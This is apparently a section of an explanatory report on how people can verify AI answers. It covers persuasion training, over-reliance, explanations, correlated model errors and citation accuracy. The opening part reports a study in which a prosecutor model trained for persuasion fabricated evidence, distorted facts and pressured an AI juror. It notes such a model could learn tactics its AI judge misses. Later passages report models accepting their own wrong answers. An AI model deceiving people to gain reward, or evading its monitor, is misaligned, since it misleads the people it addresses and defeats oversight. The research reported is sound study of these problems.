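A developer might reward persuasion directly, for example when training an AI to negotiate or sell. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied this using records of historical criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another AI, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything it made up. Its reward was essentially the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

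The training made the models more persuasive. For a juror whose belief started at 10%, the average increase grew from 49 to 86 percentage points with one model and from 37 to 86 with another. But fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. The models more often misrepresented real evidence and pressed the juror to change its mind. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones.

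The models also got worse at recognising their own fabrications, so some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than lies, but that doesn't make them easier for a listener to catch.

The researchers tried three kinds of remedy:

- **Instructions and examples.** They described acceptable and unacceptable tactics to the models and, in some versions, first trained them on examples of honest persuasion. This reduced bad tactics at first, but they came back as the models continued to train for persuasion.
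- **Practice at spotting fabrications.** The models became almost perfect at this, but used about as many bad tactics as before.
- **Penalties.** Subtracting points for each bad tactic cut their number by more than half. It worked better on pressure than on distortion of the facts.

Penalties also made the models less persuasive. With instructions and penalties, the shift in the juror's belief grew by about 26% during training, compared with at least 75% when training rewarded only that shift. The best compromise combined instructions, penalties and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model. It cut bad tactics by 60% to 72%, while the shift in belief grew by 31% for one model and 49% for the other.

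The juror was an AI model, so these figures might not apply to people. The same model also identified the bad tactics. A penalty based on its judgement could teach the prosecutor to use tactics that this model misses, just as rewarding approval can teach a model to make errors that raters miss.

### Is there a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy?

Hackenburg and colleagues found a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy in AI models' conversations with people. Instructions to use facts and evidence made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Training models to choose more persuasive replies also made them slightly less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

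The false claims seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. This suggests that a model with better knowledge could be just as persuasive without the errors.

The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier study, and 95.7% of its claims scored above the threshold for accuracy. It still changed people's minds. This is some evidence, though from only one model, that the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable.

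Models have kept getting more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models released in late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign adverts, while older models were about as persuasive as the adverts. Someone still has to decide what the models argue for. In a shopping experiment with five recent models, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that 61.2% of people picked a sponsored product when the AI could promote it in any way, and far fewer did when sponsored products only appeared among the options. The AI would presumably have been about as effective whichever products were sponsored, so its success is little evidence that these were the best ones.

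More accurate claims would help people, especially those who want to check them. But an AI could still choose true claims that all support a wrong conclusion.

### How people respond to wrong answers

People's acceptance of an answer is good evidence that it is right only if they accept right answers much more often than wrong ones. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether they do, using puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer on the others.

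In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose they consulted it 200 times and it was right 100 times. They would accept about 93 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 54% of the answers they accepted would be right, compared with 50% of all its answers. People's acceptance of an answer is therefore very weak evidence that it is right.

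The chatbot still had a large effect on their results. People without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

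This was a hard test because the wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first. People might reject errors more often when those errors contradict their intuition. Participants also chose when to consult the chatbot, and those who trusted AI more used it more, so the 79.8% may not apply to people who rarely ask.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% for the others, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. By the same calculation as before, about 61% of the answers they accepted would be right if the chatbot were right half the time. They had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of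 the feedback. Most real decisions also don't come with feedback within seconds, and the engineer may not learn for years whether leaving the bridge open was a mistake.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

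The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, because if the AI had usually been right, it would have been sensible for people to stop saying "I don't know" and use its answers. The results therefore don't measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat using pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong in a later experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do above many search results. In the experiments that measured correctness but did not pay people for accuracy, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so the AI must have replaced some right answers that people would have given on their own. In the one experiment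 that measured confidence, people's average rating was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The payments made people consult the AI less when they had the choice, and get more answers right when it was available. In the experiment that reminded them of the payments at every question, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8% with AI, and from 32% to 41% without it. In the experiment where the AI's answers appeared automatically, the share declined rose from 1% to 7% with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the payments would have less effect on declining when AI was available, but they found no significant difference.

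With these payments, answering is better than declining whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Some of this over-reliance was therefore a reasonable strategy for participants who assumed that the AI was right about most films, even though answering usually led to a loss. The participants' mistake was to assume that the AI would know small visual details that people rarely write about.

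The engineer could make the same mistake. Saying "I don't know" about the bridge would mean sending someone to inspect it tonight, and a report with a definite figure makes that seem less necessary. The experiments didn't test a system that is usually right, so it isn't clear how strong this effect would be with one. With such a system, skipping the inspection would usually do no harm, but the engineer would also be less likely to order one on the night the report was wrong.

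## What a person needs in order to verify an answer

Most experiments found that people didn't use an AI's explanations to spot bad advice, and some found that explanations made people more likely to accept it. Researchers had expected explanations to help people catch wrong answers. An explanation might list the facts that most affected a recommendation, highlight words in a document, or give the system's reasons in a few sentences.

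Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed that an explanation helps someone decide only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. They listed 29 results from earlier studies and looked for complementarity, where a person and an AI together perform better than either alone. In 24 cases, the explanation did not allow verification. There was no complementarity in 21 of these, and in the other three it also appeared when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. There was complementarity in all five cases where the explanation did allow verification.

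The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the studies' results when they did. The five successes came from tasks such as trivia questions, long reading passages and mazes, which may suit teamwork between people and AI for other reasons too. Fok and Weld also point to a similar finding that, on maths problems and puzzles, a group of people needs only one member with the right answer, as long as that member can demonstrate it and the others know enough to recognise it.

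### The maze

Suppose a person must decide whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit, and an AI says it does. Without an explanation, the person can either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which seem slow to solve but are quick to check given a solution.

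A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is yes. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the drawing is wrong, but another path may exist, so the person still has to solve the maze. If the AI answers no, it has no path to draw, but it could highlight an unbroken line of walls that separates the entrance from the exit, which would be about as easy to check.

A small change to the question can make a drawn path much less useful. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the person must identify the exit with the shortest path from the start. A path to the recommended exit shows that the exit can be reached, but not that the others are further away. They predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the person could compare the three. The person would still have to trust that the AI hadn't missed a shorter path to one of the exits.

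### Explanations that cannot settle the question

Highlighting the text that supports an AI's answer can be enough to verify one answer and nearly useless for verifying another. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, a person can check the answer by reading that sentence. Fok and Weld contrast this with sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. In their example, a film review praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to find out that the label is wrong.

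A judge can't verify an AI's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, even if the AI shows how much weight it gave to the defendant's age. The outcome hasn't happened yet, and it depends partly on things nobody has recorded. The judge can still check whether the recorded facts are accurate, and perhaps how often similar people have reoffended.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. Faithfulness matters to developers looking for faults in a system, and it may help users learn over time what the system is good at. But it doesn't make a particular answer checkable. The thousands of numerical weights in a large statistical model are a faithful account of its reasoning, but no one could use them to check a single answer by hand. Conversely, a person can check some answers without knowing how the AI reached them. If an AI draws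 a path through a maze, a person needs only the drawing to check it, even if no one could follow the method the AI used to find the path.

An account of the AI's reasoning does sometimes expose an obvious mistake, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps:

- **The AI can be wrong for a plausible reason.** A report that a bridge is sound because its strain readings are normal seems sensible, even if the fault is in a bearing that has no gauge.
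- **The AI can be right for a bad reason.** If it reports a fault and points to a dark line in a photograph, an engineer who sees that the line is a shadow may dismiss the report, although the steel has corroded somewhere else. An engineer who avoids this mistake still has to inspect the whole bridge, so the explanation has saved no time.

### Later evidence

Fok and Weld's theory predicts that the same reasoning should help people more when it is easier to check. They admit that the theory may look self-evident, but this prediction could have turned out to be false.

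*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 125 people could find errors in AI-written solutions to school maths problems. Some people saw the solution as ordinary text. Others saw the same steps one at a time with the quantities in colour, as lines of code, or as a diagram. People detected 73.5% of errors in the ordinary text and 85.6% in the diagram, and they were faster with the diagram (58 seconds per problem, compared with 65). However, the researchers drew the solutions from a pool in which 450 out of 500 contained a deliberate error, so the study gives little evidence of how often people would reject correct ones.

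Rewording an AI's justification seems to help people verify an answer less than adding new information does. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the AI's justification. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a rater who accepts everything gets 50%. Raters tended to score lower with more accurate models, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Rewriting the justifications in a simpler, more formal or more structured style had mixed effects, and adding hedges where the model was least confident barely helped. Raters did better when they saw a maths solution compared with alternative ones, with the disagreements pointed out, or when a stronger model marked doubtful claims in answers to factual questions.

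The raters in these results were three AI models, which might explain why restyling did little there while a new layout helped the people in the study by Zhou and colleagues. A diagram mainly saves effort, and an AI rater presumably doesn't get tired. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students, who judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with a justification. The difference is too small to show that justifications do harm, but they clearly weren't much help to students who could work out the problems themselves.

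*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for checking AI answers about a document. People checked answers faster with either retrieved passages or AI-written explanations than with the document alone. But the explanations also made people rely more on the answers and catch fewer of the wrong ones. This fits the report's thesis, because a retrieved passage is evidence about the answer, whereas an AI's explanation is another output to check. For complex questions, though, the whole document may be better than a few passages.

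### Whether a check is worth its cost

People may skip a check they could do because it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that much over-reliance comes from this choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain, though not necessarily consciously. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

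They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted a path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

- **Difficulty of the maze.** Without a highlighted path, people over-relied more on medium mazes than on easy ones. The path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on hard ones, where solving the maze alone took the most effort.
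- **Difficulty of the explanation.** When the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people over-relied more than with a highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
- **Obvious errors.** In one version, the path changed colour after going through a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version.
- **Payment.** People over-relied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

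In the last experiment, people could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up more for a highlighted path than for written directions, and more on medium mazes than on easy ones.

These results support the idea that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but the explanations were unusually good. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw, as if every false sentence in a chatbot's reply contained a spelling mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are less perfect, and that their results may not extend to high-stakes decisions or to questions with no definite answer.

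The same reasoning gives a rule for when someone should check. Checking is worthwhile when:

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance the check catches it) × (loss avoided) > cost of checking

Suppose on another night the system reports that the bridge is sound, and 5% of such reports are wrong. An inspection would catch 80% of the faults the system missed, and closing a faulty bridge avoids a loss of 100 units. The inspection is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 units, so the engineer should order it if it costs 3 units but not if it costs 6. If the chance of a fault were 10%, as in the original example, it would be worth 8 units, and the engineer should order it in either case.

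This simple version leaves out false alarms. If the inspector also wrongly condemned 10% of sound bridges, needless closures would cost 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.9 units on average. The inspection would then be worth only 2.1 units, and even the cheaper inspection would not be worthwhile.

The rule also implies that people should check less as an AI becomes more reliable. If only 1% of the reports were wrong, the inspection would be worth 0.8 units, so skipping it would be sensible, although every remaining error would then get through. But people can also skip checks that the rule recommends, because the person who makes the effort often doesn't bear the loss. An engineer who stays late to do the inspection is protecting the drivers on the bridge.

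### What makes a check independent

It is easy to overestimate the second number in the rule, the chance that the check catches an error the AI has made. This can be much lower than the check's overall success rate. Someone who looks at the same blurred photographs as the AI might find most faults, but few of the ones the AI missed.

A check is independent if it meets both of these conditions: it would not fail for the same reason as the output it tests, and the AI was not the only one choosing the material to examine. For example, an engineer who looks only at photographs the AI selected may read each one perfectly but will still miss a crack that appears only in a photograph the AI left out.

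The correlation between two sources' errors measures how much they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Their errors are independent if learning that one source is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. The correlation is then 0, and the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates, so two sources that are each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong on 0.25% of questions. If they were always wrong on the same questions, the correlation would be 1 and both would be wrong on 5%.

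Independence alone doesn't make a check useful. A coin toss is independent of any AI, but it would reject right answers as often as wrong ones.

### Asking the same model again

Asking a model the same question again takes little effort, and a different answer is a useful warning because both answers can't be right. Getting the same answer is much weaker evidence that it is correct, because the model may repeat its error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small and medium-sized models for rough estimates of quantities. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If each model's answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

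Averaging the 30 answers couldn't remove their shared error, because they clustered around the same wrong value. They were independent only in the sense that, on a given question, an answer above the model's average didn't make the next one more likely to be above it.

The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 repeatedly on difficult science questions and found that it was confidently wrong on every run in 28% of cases. Some of this agreement may come from the model favoring options in certain positions, and a few questions seem to have had wrong answer keys.

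Asking a model to review its answer can be just as unhelpful. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers when shown them in a new conversation. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, even though they didn't know who had written the answers. Asking the question again with the first answer hidden didn't solve the problem, because the models repeated their error or gave an answer compatible with it 79% of the time.

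More capable models also miss their own mistakes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked frontier models to review their own work on problems set in worlds with different physical laws. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained an earlier error, the model reported no errors.

Asking the same model again can help if the second request sets a different task. Jin and colleagues had the model answer again without seeing its first answer, then turned any disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as which side a shadow was on. A new run answered that question without seeing either diagnosis. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. The benefit is clearer when the second task is much easier than the first, such as checking the solution to an equation by substituting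 it back in. Computer-checked proofs, covered in a later section, take this much further.

### Asking a different model

Different models make many of the same mistakes, so a model from another company is not a fully independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

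Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right more than 99% of the time when they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they are right about 95% of the time when they agree, only slightly better than the 92% for one judge alone.

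When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user could not tell which one. Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

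This overlap arises partly because some questions are hard for every model, and wrong answer keys can add to it. The overlap also varies a lot between tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, although a group of other models averaged 0.90. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can select right answers better than process reward models, which are trained to grade each step of a solution. So a second model can be a useful check, but it may not be independent even if another company made it.

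Choosing a model that differs in other ways may help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to compare the patterns shared by 38 models' writing. Pairs that shared fewer patterns tended to make fewer of the same errors on unrelated tests, though the relationship was modest. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and smaller open models were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Adding five smaller models to six frontier ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the smaller models were wrong much more often, so a vote among only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%.

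It also seems better not to show the second model the first one's answer. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models got 49.9% of questions right after reading irrelevant text, but only 30.0% after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The effect was weaker for other sources, and Claude hardly ever followed a wrong answer attributed to an AI. Letting models discuss their answers can also make the answers look more certain without making them much more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of the same model debate for three rounds, the spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed.

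### Finding a web page that repeats the claim

A person who doubts an AI's claim may search for it and find a page that makes the same claim. How independent this check is depends on where the page's author got the claim. If the AI used the same page, the person can confirm that the AI read it correctly, but not that the page is right. If the page's author copied the claim from a chatbot, it would appear there whether or not it was true, so the page is almost no evidence for it.

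The sources a person uses to check an AI answer may also be AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimated that this was true of about 16% of the sources that four AI search engines cited in answers about politics, health and the environment. An AI-generated page may still be accurate, and may come from a different model, but that model could share the first one's mistakes. Finding the same claim on ten pages doesn't help if they all copied it from one mistaken article. A record that someone made for another purpose is more useful. The fixture list in the West Midlands case is an example, because nobody compiling it would have depended on Copilot's answer.

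The engineer can wrongly assume that a second AI system is independent of the first, as a reader can with a second web page. Suppose the first system reports that the bridge is sound, with a 5% chance that it has missed a fault. The engineer gives the same photographs and readings to another company's system, which also finds nothing. The second system catches 80% of all faults, but only 20% of those the first one missed. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of a fault has fallen only from 5% to about 4%. An inspection that costs 3 units and would catch 80% of the remaining faults is worth about 3.2 units, so the engineer should still order it. An engineer who assumed the two systems were independent would put the chance of a fault at about 1%, value the inspection at 0.8 units, and decide against it.

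## What citations and quotations do for the reader

A citation can make a sentence easier to check by showing the reader where to find the evidence for it. How much it helps depends on whether the source exists, supports the sentence, and is right, and on whether the reader looks at it.

Suppose the AI in the bridge example writes that contractors replaced the bearings in 2019, and cites an inspection report. The citation can pass any three of these tests and fail the other:

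| Failed test | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The AI garbled the report's number, so the engineer searches for it and finds nothing. The real report does confirm the replacement. |
| The source supports the sentence | The report is real and accurate, but it describes an inspection of the bearings in 2019, not a replacement. |
| The source is right | The report does describe a replacement, but its author confused this bridge with another one. |
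| The reader looks | The report exists, is accurate and confirms the replacement, but the engineer never opens it. |

An engineer who tries to open the report will notice a garbled number or a missing replacement. To find out whether the report's author was mistaken, the engineer needs an independent check, such as the contractor's invoice. In the last row, the engineer believes something true, but would have believed it just as readily if the AI had made up the report.

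### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced the usual measures of whether sources support an answer. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision only if no single citation fully supports the statement but all its citations together do.

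Suppose the engineer gets an answer with five sentences and six citations, A to F:

| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1974. | A gives the date. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Contractors replaced the bearings in 2019. | B confirms this. C is about another bridge. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Inspectors found no cracks in the deck or the piers. | D covers the deck and E the piers. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
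| Strain readings have been steady for ten years. | F covers only the last two years. | No | 0 of 1 |
| Traffic has grown by a fifth since 2020. | None | No | None to count |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. A system needs to do well on both measures. Deleting C and F would raise precision to 100% without supporting any more sentences. Citing every document after every sentence might raise recall, but most of the citations would be irrelevant.

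Neither measure shows whether an answer is true. The sentence about traffic lowers recall even if it is correct, and the sentence about the bearings raises recall even if B is wrong.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people judge four AI search engines' answers to 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. Engines whose answers seemed more useful tended to have less precise citations. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. The engines with more precise citations often copied their sources closely, which ensured support even when the copied text didn't answer the question.

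### How well current citations hold up

Most AI citations now lead to a real source, but that source may not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the citations from two of the models existed, but the third often invented clinical trial registration numbers. Of the citations that existed, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second AI grader put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Invented citations are also still a problem, and Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings that contained them.

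Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers above many search results, produced very different figures. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these didn't appear in any cited page, but some contradicted one. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers didn't read cited social media posts. If those posts supported as many of the doubtful claims as possible, the figure would fall to 5.3%.

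Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. One of Google's overviews told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its cited pages advised.

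Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in their 74 health overviews, so the subject of health doesn't explain the gap. The questions probably explain some of it, since those in the second audit averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation in detail. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the overview backed it up, and the two teams used different AI checkers. Neither figure is therefore a general error rate for AI search.

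Figures also depend on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 11% of the claims lacked support, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one such claim. This helps to explain some high figures. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of models' responses were not fully supported, although for GPT-4o with web search about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) also counted whole answers in its audit of AI answers about news. It found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of them and major accuracy problems in 20%.

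Some sentences are unsupported because a system can write a sentence first and look for a citation afterwards. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a study of a model's inner workings by van Dort and Heuss, who found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A well-formed citation is therefore weak evidence that the AI got its claim from that source.

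### Whether the source is right

Supporting an answer's statements with good citations doesn't seem to make the answer much better. Agnoli and colleagues had an AI model grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. The scores were unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. Overviews without citations earned 40% of the available points, and the others earned 39%. The overviews lost most of their points for leaving things out, which accurate citations can't fix. But scores for accuracy alone were also unrelated to citation support, and there was only a weak relationship for shorter questions.

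The two audits also compared the quality of cited websites with that of ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues found that the overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible ones than the top three results. Agnoli and colleagues found that cited pages scored slightly lower than the top five results on four of six quality criteria. The cited pages seem to be better than a typical search result, but no better than the first few results, which are the ones people usually read.

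A site's reputation is at best a rough guide to whether a particular page is right. In the first audit, the sites' credibility was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims. AI search engines may also have trouble reaching good sources. *Synthetic Sources?* cites earlier research in which reputable news sites blocked AI companies' web crawlers more often than sites that publish misinformation did.

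### Whether readers look

People seldom open the sources cited in AI answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The sample was tiny, and people can read a link without hovering over or clicking on it, but judging accuracy gave these students a reason to check the references.

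A larger experiment found even less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Those whose answers came with citations hovered over one, which revealed the web address, in only 9.8% of cases, though 42% of them did so at least once.

If 11 of 100 cited claims lack support, a reader who checks 10 at random will find about one of the 11 on average. Readers can find more by checking the claims they doubt, and participants did check more often when they trusted an answer less. But this doesn't help readers find convincing errors.

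Experts also skip these checks. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Readers of a published paper may assume its reviewers checked the references, while the reviewers assume its authors did.

### What citations do to trust

Citations increase trust even among people who don't check them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of US adults AI search results on nine topics, such as inflation and gun control. The whole experiment had 4,927 participants. References made people trust the results more, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, broken or made up. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, and it was larger for people without a college degree.

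Ding and colleagues gave people answers with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were pages from a web search for the answer. For others, they were random pages from other participants' questions. Average trust on a 10-point scale was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

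Both experiments showed that citations raise trust and that even bad ones can do so, but the results differed on whether people trust bad citations less. They may have differed because a random web address was often obviously irrelevant, like a recipe site cited for the distance to the Moon, whereas an invented reference can look right for the topic. If so, people notice citations that look wrong but miss plausible ones that don't support the answer.

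Evidence also conflicts on whether more citations increase trust. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which more citations made answers seem more credible, regardless of whether they supported the claims. Ding and colleagues found no such effect on trust, but more citations did lead to more checking. Of the people who got five citations per answer, 58% checked at least one during the experiment, compared with 25% of those who got one. Some of that difference may come from people putting the mouse on a citation by accident, which is more likely when there are five.

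References can be useful as well as misleading. Li and Aral found that people clicked more and spent longer on results that had references. The review by Blanchard and colleagues also links source citations to less reliance on wrong answers. This can be true even though citations increase trust, because people who open a source can catch an error it exposes, while others see only that a source exists.

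### A claim that lost its source

An organisation needs to record where a claim came from. For example, West Midlands Police got a fictitious football match from Microsoft Copilot, but the chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that it had come from a Google search. Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* quotes his later letter, in which he wrote that he and an assistant chief constable had both believed this until shortly before the letter.

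Two senior officers therefore gave Parliament the wrong origin for a claim in their own force's report. If the report had linked the claim to a match record, anyone who followed the link would have found that there was no such match. If the officer who added the claim had recorded that it came from Copilot, a colleague would at least have known to check it.

A link helps only if someone wants to follow it, and confirmation bias made that less likely in the force's case. Guildford retired on 16 January 2026. The region's police and crime commissioner then referred him to the police watchdog, according to Morris (2026) in *West Midlands Police issues ‘full and sincere’ apology for supporter ban*.

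### From quotation to synthesis

How long a citation takes to check depends partly on how far the answer's wording is from the source's. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, distinguish five kinds of answer. The examples here use an imaginary inspection report on the bridge's four bearings:

| Kind of answer | Relation to the source | Example |
|---|---|---|
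| Extracts | Passages from the source and nothing else | The report's whole paragraph on bearings |
| Quotation | Exact quotations joined by a few other words | Inspectors found "light surface rust on bearing 3" and "no rust on bearings 1, 2 and 4". |
| Paraphrase | The same information in new words | Bearing 3 is slightly rusty on the surface, and the other three are free of rust. |
| Entailed summary | No more information than the source, and often less | One of the four bearings has some rust. |
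| Free synthesis | May add claims that the source doesn't support | One of the four bearings has some rust, which is normal at this age. |

A reader can check a quotation by finding the same words in the source and making sure the context doesn't change their meaning. To check a paraphrase or a summary, the reader also has to judge whether the new wording means the same thing as the original or follows from it. In the free synthesis, the claim most likely to influence the engineer is that the rust is normal, and the engineer can't confirm it from the report.

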